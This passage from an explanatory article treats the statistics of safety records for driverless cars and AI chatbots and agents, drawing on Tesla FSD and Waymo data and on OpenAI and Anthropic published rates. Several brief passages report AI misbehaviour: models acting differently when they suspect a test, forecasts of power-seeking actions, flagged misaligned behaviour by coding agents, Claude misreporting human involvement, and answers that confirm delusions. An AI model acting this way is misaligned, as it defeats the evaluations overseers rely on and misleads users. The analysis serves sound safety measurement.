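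"Smaller" here means fewer incidents, not fewer miles. On North American motorways in 2025, FSD had 142 major collisions and manual driving had 2,430. Under the Poisson model, FSD's count accounts for about 94% of the variance in their ratio, so more data on manual driving would add almost no precision.

### When incidents cluster

If a storm or a faulty update affects many users at once, incident counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. This *overdispersion* makes exact Poisson intervals too narrow.

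When counts vary more than a Poisson model assumes, a simple correction is to multiply the standard error by the square root of the variance-to-mean ratio. Tesla's European test drivers had 37 automatic emergency-braking events in about 54,000 miles of FSD driving on local streets, or 683 per million miles. The Poisson interval is 481 to 941. But the variance of the daily counts was 6.3 times their mean, so the standard error should be about 2.5 times as large, which widens the interval to roughly 305 to 1,530. This may overcorrect, because daily counts also vary with the miles driven each day.

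Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If the variance were twice the mean, under a negative binomial model, the 3 in the rule of three would become 4.3. The chance of FSD's zero count on motorways in July, at the manual rate, would rise from 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 380. The upper bound would rise from 0.115 to 0.17 per million miles, which is still half the manual rate. Doubling the variance is probably too pessimistic here, since the variance of FSD's daily major collisions in North America was close to the mean on every type of road.

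### Partial pooling

An analyst with several thin strata can report each one separately, which gives erratic rates, or combine them all, which hides real differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each stratum's rate towards the average, and moves it furthest where there is least data. In its simplest Bayesian form:

**pooled rate = (k + K × μ) / (n + K)**

Here k and n are the stratum's incidents and exposure, and μ is the average rate over all strata. K is the weight given to that average, in units of exposure. It is small if the strata's rates differ much more than chance would produce, and large otherwise.

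FSD's major collisions on North American local streets in 2025 illustrate the method, with periods as the strata:

| Period | Collisions | Miles (millions) | Rate per million miles | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4 | 16.9 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| April–June | 14 | 22.0 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| July–September | 16 | 30.3 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| October | 15 | 13.0 | 1.16 | 0.95 |

The average is 0.597, and the variation between the four periods implies a K of about 7.7 million miles. October's pooled rate is therefore (15 + 7.7 × 0.597) / (13.0 + 7.7) = 0.95. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had a rate of 1.03 on local streets that month, so FSD looks worse than manual driving before pooling and slightly better afterwards. There were too few collisions to be confident in either ranking.

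On arterial roads, FSD had one major collision in October, a rate of 0.03 per million miles. The rates in the four periods differ no more than chance would produce, so the method replaces October's rate with the average of 0.14.

K is uncertain when there are only four strata. Partial pooling also assumes that the analyst knows no reason why one stratum should differ from the others.

### Software updates

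A software update can be a reason not to pool data from different months. Tesla notes that its European test data come from a mix of software versions, with a change from version 13 to version 14 around October 2025. If American customers got version 14 at about the same time, the October figures partly describe a different system, and pooling them with those from earlier months could hide a new fault.

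The October rise on local streets is suggestive, but local streets in October is one of 16 combinations of road and period that someone could have picked out. Across all roads, FSD had 0.21 major collisions per million miles in October and 0.20 in the nine months before, so there is no sign that its safety got worse overall.

Strictly, each version of a self-driving system has its own record, which starts at zero miles at release. Earlier data is still useful after a small bug fix, but counting it in full is risky if the company has replaced the driving model. An analyst can give the old record partial weight, for example by counting 100 million old miles as 20 million and reducing the number of incidents by the same proportion, and then check whether other weights change the conclusion.

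This matters less for larger fleets. Cars with FSD averaged about 6.3 million miles a day in North America in 2025, so a single version could reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about six weeks, though under supervision. At their pace in late summer 2026, Tesla's robotaxis would need more than 30 years to cover that distance. New hardware raises the same problem. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi. That count can't be converted to a crash rate without the Cybercab's own mileage, and adding it to the Model Y's record would mix two vehicles.

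### Near misses as substitutes

When serious incidents are too rare to compare, analysts often count near misses, which are far more common. On local streets in 2025, FSD had 49 major collisions but 4,590 automatic emergency-braking events. Analysts can therefore estimate the rate of braking events to within about 3%, compared with about 30% for major collisions.

Near misses are a valid substitute only if they lead to harm equally often in both systems:

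**rate ratio for harm = rate ratio for near misses × ratio of harms per near miss**

Tesla argues that emergency braking is a good measure because the system brakes only when a crash is imminent. It also cites research on sharp cornering, in which bends where more drivers exceeded a sideways acceleration of about 0.3 g had more crashes. Tesla's collision data allow a direct test of the braking measure:

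| Road | Braking events: FSD rate / manual rate | Major collisions: FSD rate / manual rate | Collisions per 1,000 braking events, manual | Collisions per 1,000 braking events, FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.26 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Arterial roads | 0.20 | 0.31 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Urban collectors | 0.19 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Local streets | 0.16 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 10.7 |

Braking events are a good guide to major collisions in some respects. Under both FSD and manual driving, the two measures rank the four types of road in the same order, from motorways, with the fewest per mile, to local streets, with the most. FSD also has the lower rate of both on every type of road.

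But near misses greatly exaggerate the difference. On local streets, FSD had 84% fewer braking events, its largest advantage on any type of road, but only 40% fewer major collisions, its smallest. The European customer figures for August have the same problem, with 13.8 times fewer braking events but only 4.1 times fewer collisions. FSD or its driver may resolve the easier conflicts before emergency braking is needed, leaving the more dangerous ones. Emergency braking is also a poor indicator of some crashes, such as being hit from the side.

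Comparing near misses can also understate the difference in collisions. In Tesla's study of motorway lane changes, FSD had 82% fewer braking events per lane change but 99% fewer minor collisions.

Who supervises the system may also matter. On local streets, Tesla's European test drivers, who intervene as little as possible, had 683 braking events per million miles with FSD, about the same as the 654 for customers driving by hand. American customers using FSD had far fewer than manual drivers. Part of the American reduction may come from drivers taking over early or switching FSD off in difficult places, although the interval around the European figure is wide enough that a real reduction is possible there too.

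Near-miss counts are more reliable for tracking one system over time than for ranking two systems. They can, for instance, give an early warning after an update. Even when tracking one system, the analyst should check the number of harms per near miss whenever enough harms have accumulated, because an update that changes when the system brakes can change the number of near misses without changing the danger.

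## What a narrow deployment's record says about broad use

Operators often start with a narrow scope and widen it later. For example, they may open a chatbot for hospital staff to the public, or let a taxi service use motorways. At that point the only safety record comes from the narrow deployment. However long and clean that record is, it covers only the kinds of use that produced it, so an analyst needs extra assumptions to draw conclusions about the wider scope.

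### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can apply a finding from one population to another. In their simplest example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect in each age group, and somebody wants to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is the average of the Los Angeles effects, weighted by New York's ages. The equivalent for incident rates is:

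**broad rate = Σ W_s × h_s**

This is direct standardization, with W_s taken from the broad use and h_s from the narrow deployment, but here the result is a prediction about use that hasn't happened yet. It holds under two conditions:

- Every stratum of the broad use also occurred in the narrow deployment.
- The incident rate within each stratum stays the same when the scope widens.

The first condition is the overlap requirement again, and an analyst can check it by listing the strata. The second is harder to check because the narrow record contains no evidence about it. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that the two cities differ in those skills. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn the skills earlier, and it needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data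 can be identical in both cases.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose that experts have 10 incidents per million conversations and novices have 100, but the company records only whether a question was long or short. In the hospital, experts write 90% of the long questions, so the rate for long questions is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 per million. Among the public, experts write half of them, so the rate is 55 per million, almost three times as high for the same stratum. Grouping conversations by the user's expertise would have avoided the error.

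Pearl and Bareinboim recommend drawing a diagram of causes and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. For an AI system, these could include the users' intentions, the software version, the tools and the supervision. If a mark points directly at the incidents, the simple formula isn't valid. An analyst who marks every mechanism can't apply any of the narrow deployment's record to broad use.

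### A bound for the part nobody has seen

When the first condition fails, an analyst can still calculate how safe the new part would have to be. Take an invented chatbot that has had no incidents in 3 million conversations within a narrow scope. By the rule of three, its rate there is at most 1 per million. The company wants to widen the scope, expects 30% of the broad use to be of a new kind, and will accept 2 incidents per million overall. If x is the rate in the new part, then:

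**0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × x ≤ 2, so x ≤ 4.3 per million**

The narrow deployment's 3 million conversations put no limit on x. Showing that x is at most 4.3 would take about (3 / 4.3) million ≈ 690,000 conversations of the new kind with no incidents, or about 1.1 million with one incident.

Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). To get 95% for the pair, the company could use 97.5% for each, which raises the number of new conversations required to about 970,000.

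But the company cares about the total rate, and 690,000 new conversations without an incident are more than enough to show that it is below 2 per million. If the total were 2 per million or higher, two clean records would be most likely if the old use were harmless and the new use had 6.7 incidents per million. Even then, the chance of no incidents in 690,000 new conversations would be e^(−6.7 × 0.69), or about 1%. About 450,000 would be enough for 95% confidence in the total.

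All of this assumes that the old kinds of use keep their old rate and that the test conversations resemble the real ones.

### Waymo in Austin and Atlanta

One argument for applying a narrow deployment's record to broad use is that the system uses the same components in both. Another is that a system's safety relative to humans should vary less between settings than its absolute accident rate. A dangerous junction, for example, raises the crash rate of human drivers and self-driving systems alike.

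Waymo's expansion allows a rough test of both ideas. The table uses its record in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles to predict its injury crashes in two newer cities, first from its crash rate per mile and then from its reduction relative to human drivers:

| | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles to June 2026 (millions) | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Injury crashes predicted from Waymo's rate per mile | 14 | 6 |
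| Injury crashes predicted from its reduction relative to humans | 13 | 10 |
| Injury crashes recorded | 11 | 7 |

Both predictions were fairly good, and chance could explain the remaining errors. This supports the argument from shared components, at least for one outcome on similar kinds of street. The predictions aren't true forecasts, though, because the figures for the three older cities include miles driven after the newer ones opened.

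The second argument has weaker support. Across all five cities, Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies by a factor of 1.7, while the ratio of that rate to the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.5. This may be because the human rate depends heavily on things like speeding and drink-driving, which affect a driverless car only through other people's mistakes. Relative safety is probably a better guide for new settings that are hard for both the system and human drivers, such as icy roads, but not for new settings in general.

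Shared components also spread faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's own account, describes a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

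The rate changed within an existing stratum, on a kind of road the cars already used, so the second condition failed even though the permitted scope stayed the same. Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it.

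### Waymo on motorways

Waymo began offering motorway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. Its safety record on city streets was encouraging, and human drivers have far fewer injury crashes per mile on motorways than on other roads, so anyone extrapolating from Waymo's record would have expected a low rate on motorways too.

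The trouble came from roadworks. The events below are from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six events | Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made operational changes |
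| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted motorway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed from 25 June with new software |
| 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame | California banned Waymo from its motorways on 11 November |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | This also contributed to the ban |

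KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless motorway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped motorway rides in all five areas where it offered them. It also issued a new recall and was still developing the remedy in late November. A second recall, filed on the same day, followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

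Experience with roadworks on city streets did not carry over to motorways. The June recall covered only vehicles capable of driverless motorway driving. It said the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards. The second fault involves a trade-off that had not arisen in the same form on city streets, so roadworks made up at least two strata.

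Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. Its record of injury crashes did not predict these failures but is consistent with them, and someone who judged the expansion by injuries alone might have seen no problem before the ban. Waymo still points to its 82% reduction in injury crashes. That figure is good evidence about city streets, but as Lin and colleagues argue, a conclusion about conditions outside the operational design domain needs evidence from those conditions. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, though, and without a count of closures encountered, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do so more often.

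The number of closures would also be the right measure of exposure. The cars made 16 of these incursions on four days, because every car that arrives at a closure can misread it in the same way. Millions of ordinary motorway miles are little evidence of how the cars will handle the next closure.

It is also hard to confirm that a fix for such a rare failure works. Before June, the incursions in the table fell on three days in roughly 26 weeks of public motorway rides. If the fix did nothing and the amount of driving stayed the same, the chance of no incursions in the 19 weeks from 25 June to 5 November would have been about 11%. So even if there were none, that was weak evidence that the software had improved.

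Some failures disappear from the record because the operator narrows the system's permitted use. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy, in which Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. This was a sensible precaution after one event, but a clean record afterwards would be no evidence that the cars could now handle floods.

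### Open access and the recognition of tests

The narrow record may also come from vetted users who, like the nurses in the hospital example, make few harmful requests. Suppose that opening the invented chatbot to everyone brings one malicious request in every 10,000 conversations, and that the chatbot complies with 5% of those requests. That adds 5 incidents per million conversations, more than twice the acceptable total.

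Malicious users also look for weaknesses and share what works. If a published trick raises compliance from 5% to 50%, the rate of 5 incidents per million rises to 50 without any change to the software. The transport formula can't predict this, because the attackers' choices change both the mix and the rates. This objection is serious for chatbots and agents that can help someone do harm, but weaker for driverless cars, where most of the danger comes from ordinary traffic.

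Some models behave differently when they suspect a test, as the cybersecurity scenarios with the newer Anthropic models suggested. Suppose a model has no incidents in a million test conversations. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 incidents per million. But if the model recognises 90% of the conversations as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound for that behaviour is 30 per million. If it recognises all of them, the tests can't bound its incident rate when it doesn't suspect a test.

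This objection counts more against laboratory tests than against a narrow deployment, where the users and their problems are real. So a small public release is better evidence than a larger number of simulated conversations, other things being equal. But a model could behave differently in broad use if its behavior depends on signs that it is in a restricted product, such as its instructions or the uniformity of the questions. Varying the instructions during the narrow deployment would reveal some of that dependence.

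### Proven in use

Long before anyone deployed driverless cars, engineers had to decide how much weight to give a component's good record. They call a component *proven in use* if its past operation supports a claim that it is safe enough for a new system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) names two standards that include proven-in-use arguments, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and EN 50129 for railway signalling.

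IEC 61508 limits the argument from past use to a particular version of a component with a restricted, specified function. The new conditions of use must be the same as the earlier ones or sufficiently close, and engineers must analyse and test any differences. A valve controller moving to another chemical plant could qualify. A general-purpose chatbot would not, because its function is not restricted, and a driving system that gets new software every few weeks would have difficulty meeting the version requirement. Waymo's move to motorways would at least have required a separate analysis of the differences.

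*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) points out that such rules don't specify how much weight the old evidence should get. In practice, assessors tend to count all of it, which can make them overconfident, or none of it, which wastes evidence that was expensive to collect.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a method for the cases in between, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a full description of how likely each possible failure rate is before any data arrive, and few assessors can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer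 while still fitting those beliefs.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a driverless car that moves from City A to City B. The goal is 95% confidence that its death rate in B is no higher than that of human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The assessor starts with two beliefs:

- With 90% confidence, the car in City A is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. This might come from simulations and from checks of a separate safety system.
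- With 99% confidence, City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A.

For City A alone, the method requires 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. The difference comes from the first belief. An assessor who was only 10% confident in that belief would need 476 million miles.

Suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles in City A. The most pessimistic prior for City B contains just three possibilities. Each one's weight is multiplied by the chance of a record without deaths if that possibility were true, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%:

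| Possibility | Weight at the start | After 69 million miles in A | After 19 million more in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than humans in both cities | 89% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Slightly worse than humans in both | 10% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Almost perfect in A, slightly worse than humans in B | 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

If the car were about as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of no deaths in 69 million miles would be e^(−0.75), or 47%. The miles in City A roughly halve the weight of the second possibility. They don't reduce the weight of the third, which predicts no deaths in City A. Only driving in City B counts against it, and that takes about 19 million miles.

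The result depends heavily on the second belief. If the assessor were certain that B is no worse than A, the car would need no miles in B. With 80% confidence instead of 99%, it would need about 170 million, more than twice what City A required. City B can require more miles than City A, despite the good record and the assessor's favourable opinion of B, because the strong initial belief, that the car is probably 100 times safer than human drivers, applied directly only to A.

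More evidence from City A can make the requirement for City B stricter. Past a certain point, further miles without a failure mainly make it more likely that the car is almost perfect in A, and such a car may still be worse than human drivers in B. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

In the later paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the city the same and change the season. In their example, adverse scenarios such as rain in poor light make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They take this to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Under their other assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates.

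These calculations improve on counting everything or nothing, but the critical number is still a judgement. The drop from 14% to 9% supports the belief that summer is easier, but it doesn't show whether that belief deserves 90% confidence or 70%. For Waymo's motorways, an assessor in 2025 would have had to estimate the probability that motorways contained no worse hazard for the software, including hazards nobody had thought of. The model also assumes that each mile carries the same independent risk, which clearly wasn't true of the closed lanes.

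Logs that don't record the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. In one of their examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, raising two false alarms and missing two dangers. If the monitor moved to a place with ten times as many dangers, it might miss about 20 in the same number of decisions. An assessor who knew only that the monitor had made four errors could not make that estimate.

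### Widening the scope in stages

The strongest practical argument for relying on a narrow record is that an operator needs to do so only briefly, since it can allow a little of the new use, collect evidence and then allow more.

The invented chatbot shows why this works. If the new kind of conversation makes up 1% of use instead of 30%, the overall rate stays under 2 incidents per million as long as the new kind has at most 101 per million. Showing that takes about 30,000 conversations of the new kind without an incident, and at a 1% share the first 3 million conversations include that many. Even at 100 incidents per million, those 30,000 would lead to about three incidents. After that, each doubling of the share takes at most about 3 million more conversations overall. Going straight from 1% to 10% would take about 24 million more, because only 1% of them would be of the new kind.

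Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of staged deployment by Bishop and colleagues, called *confidence bootstrapping*. It bases each stage on a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will run without failure for a limited period. The operator needs only enough confidence for the next stage, and safe operation during that stage helps justify a longer one.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also expands in steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. The motorway events are a mixed result for this approach. The fault came to light before anyone was hurt in a closure, which is the purpose of expanding in stages. But the trials did not reveal it before public rides began, and similar incursions followed the first remedy. A stage provides useful evidence only if it includes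 enough of the rare condition, in this case closures, so Waymo's next stage should specify a number of closures as well as miles.

Releasing a system in stages is also less useful against misuse, because attackers may ignore a product with few users and arrive once it is popular. The early stages would then look safer than the later ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models offer a kind of evidence that driving records lack. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question might get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. An analyst who estimates this probability for each test query learns about the risk of a dangerous answer even if every answer in the test was safe.

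*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* found that the highest chance of a dangerous answer from any single query in a sample rises predictably with the number of queries. In a simplified, invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Asking each of the 10,000 queries once would almost certainly produce no dangerous answers. But if the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million queries will get a dangerous answer one time in ten.

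Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predicted the appearance of several undesirable behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. That figure shows how far the forecasts extended, not how accurate they were, so a company using the method should keep comparing its forecasts with observed behaviour as traffic grows.

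The method addresses growth in the amount of use, such as a narrow product going from 10,000 to 10 million similar queries. If the new users also ask different kinds of question, the trend in the old queries doesn't apply to the new ones, and the company needs a sample of those. It could collect that sample during the first stage of a staged release and then forecast from there. The elicitation probabilities will be too low if the model behaves better because it recognises the test.

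### From a broad record to a narrow use

It is usually easier to infer the safety of a narrow use from a broad record than the reverse, because the broad record is more likely to include the conditions of the narrow use. The analyst should use the rate under those conditions, not the overall rate. In 2025, for example, Tesla's FSD had 0.20 major collisions per million miles across all North American roads, but 0.60 on local streets. A delivery service that drove only on local streets should start from the 0.60 figure.

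If the operator publishes only an overall rate, it still sets an upper limit. A stratum can't contain more incidents than the whole record does, so:

**h_s ≤ overall rate / w_s**

Local streets made up 4.3% of FSD's miles, so the rate on them could have been at most 0.20 / 0.043 = 4.7 per million. The actual rate was about an eighth of that. This limit is more useful when the narrow use makes up most of the broad use, and almost useless when it makes up only a small share.

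A large record may also include very few examples of a particular use. Suppose a general chatbot has had no incidents in 100 million conversations, of which 10,000 were about one rare medicine. The upper bound on the incident rate is 0.03 per million for all conversations but 300 per million for those about the medicine. The second figure would not reassure a clinic that wanted a chatbot only for questions about that medicine.

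Narrow products often differ from broad ones in more than scope. A company that builds a specialist assistant on a general model may add new instructions, a database or the power to change a customer's account, and users may check its answers less because it looks like an expert. Each change can alter the incident rate within a stratum. Removing the human supervisor can also alter it, so FSD's supervised miles don't provide an incident rate for Tesla's driverless robotaxis.

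## Comparing chatbots and AI agents with the data available

Since October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several rates for chatbots and agents, measured in real use or on real tasks. The main sources for conversations are OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The main sources for agents are Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and OpenAI's system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for GPT-6 Astra.

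| Source | Event | Detector | Exposure and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a user | Automated, accuracy unpublished | ChatGPT's weekly users and messages, sample size unpublished | 0.07% of users, 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI | Signs of suicidal thinking in a user | As above | As above | 0.15% of users (explicit signs of planning or intent), 0.05% of messages (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
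| OpenAI | Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | As above | As above | 0.15% of users, 0.03% of messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | Two Claude models | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, 12–19 December 2025 | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severely vulnerable user | As above | As above | About 0.3% of conversations |
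| Anthropic | Irreversible action by an agent | Claude | 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents | 0.8% of tool calls |
| OpenAI | Higher-severity misaligned behaviour by a coding agent | Automated flags | Simulation on over 54,000 internal tasks | About half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol |

None of OpenAI's figures can be compared with Anthropic's. The two closest, 0.07% for ChatGPT and 0.076% for Claude, measure different things. The first is the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania during a week, however ChatGPT responded. The second is the share of conversations in which Claude did something like confirming a delusion or inventing information. The units also differ, so if each Claude user had ten conversations that week and nobody was affected twice, 0.076% of conversations would be 0.76% of users.

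OpenAI counts a user who mentions a plan for suicide whether ChatGPT answers well or badly, so its percentages measure how much of ChatGPT's use falls in a risky stratum (w_s). To calculate an incident rate, an analyst would also need to know how often the answers were harmful.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in difficult real conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. It has not published the starting rate, so this result can't be compared with another company's product. OpenAI does give rates for a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, where the share of bad responses fell from 73% to 8%. That is an 89% reduction, considerably more than the 65% in real use, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests are not representative of ordinary traffic.

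The shares are also getting old. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new shares. By September the total had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which describes a test of model responses, not a survey of users. Applying the 0.15% to a billion people gives 1.5 million a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But this assumes that neither the users nor the detector changed in a year, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable.

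### Comparisons within one source

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort users' beliefs, leave them with value judgements that aren't their own, or lead them to actions they may regret. They used the same detector and definition throughout, on conversations from a single week. The share with moderate or severe potential was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for healthcare and wellness, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A version of Claude restricted to programming would therefore have a much lower crude rate than the general product, even if it gave the same answers.

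The share of problematic conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations on which users had left feedback. The researchers note that a change in who leaves feedback could explain the rise.

They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so an operator that relies on complaints to find this kind of harm will miss most of it.

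OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol uses the same tasks for both models, so differences in the mix of use don't affect the result. If the flags catch both models' misbehaviour equally well, the comparison supports a claim about how the two models' misbehaviour compares on OpenAI's own coding work. It doesn't give an incident rate for customers. OpenAI has since added misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool use outside the company, so it could in principle calculate that rate.

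Anthropic's agent study mostly measures exposure. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. With 0.8% of tool calls irreversible, a rate of 1 incident per million calls would become 125 per million irreversible calls if those calls caused all the incidents.

Anthropic can't reliably link the calls from customers' agents into sessions, so these data can't be used to calculate a rate per job. A workflow with 500 calls counts 500 times as much as one with a single call, and some of the calls come from tests. Supervision also varies with task complexity. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

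A single model can have several safety records, depending on how it is deployed. Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. In tests of another model, Opus 5, Anthropic found that it handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its instructions include safety rules, than through the programming interface with no instructions. An incident rate for Opus 5 would therefore depend on how much of its use came through each route.

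System cards also describe misbehaviour without giving a rate. In its summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught "rare cases" of problem behaviour.

Outside testers can avoid most of these problems by giving every product the same conversations. Transluce, an independent research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental-health crisis and 77 model variants. It used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with role-play and creative writing about suicide. A test like this can rank models on a fixed mix of conversations, but it can't measure how often real users come to harm.

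### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Most of the published rates come from automated detectors looking for rare events. If p is the true share of conversations with the event, s is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and f is the share of ordinary conversations that it wrongly flags, then:

**flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f**

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a crisis and that the detector catches 90% of them. A million conversations contain 100 crises, and the result depends almost entirely on f:

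| Ordinary conversations wrongly flagged | Crises flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If one conversation in 10,000 involves a crisis, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations would put the crisis rate at about 1%, a hundred times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing its detector to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Its post doesn't give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the published figures.

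False alarms also distort comparisons. Suppose that product A has 1 crisis per 10,000 conversations and product B has 3. If both used the same detector, with a false-alarm rate (f) of 0.1%, A would have 10.9 flags per 10,000 conversations and B 12.7, so B's crisis rate would look only 17% higher than A's when it is three times as high. If B's detector had an f of 0.05%, B would have only 7.7 flags and would appear safer than A.

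False alarms inflate counts of users more than counts of messages, because each message a user sends is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000 and a typical user sends 50 messages a week, it will wrongly flag about 0.05% of users each week. False alarms at that rate would account for a tenth of the messages OpenAI reports as flagged for psychosis or mania, but about 70% of the flagged users. OpenAI has not explained how it gets from messages to users, so this calculation only illustrates how sensitive the user figure could be to false alarms.

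False alarms can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If Sol had received 100 flags in OpenAI's coding simulation and Astra 50, and 40 of each model's flags were false, real misbehaviour would have fallen by 83%, from 60 cases to 10, while flags would have fallen by 50%.

The Claude study documents its detector better, but the documentation doesn't show how many of the severe cases are real. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, keeping almost 90% of the relevant ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a moderate conversation rated severe as agreement. The sample had about 1,140 conversations rated severe for reality distortion and, judging by the 7,200 that the researchers grouped into clusters, some 6,000 rated moderate. If the model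 had wrongly rated just 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, they would account for about a quarter of the severe total.

An operator can solve the formula for p:

**p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)**

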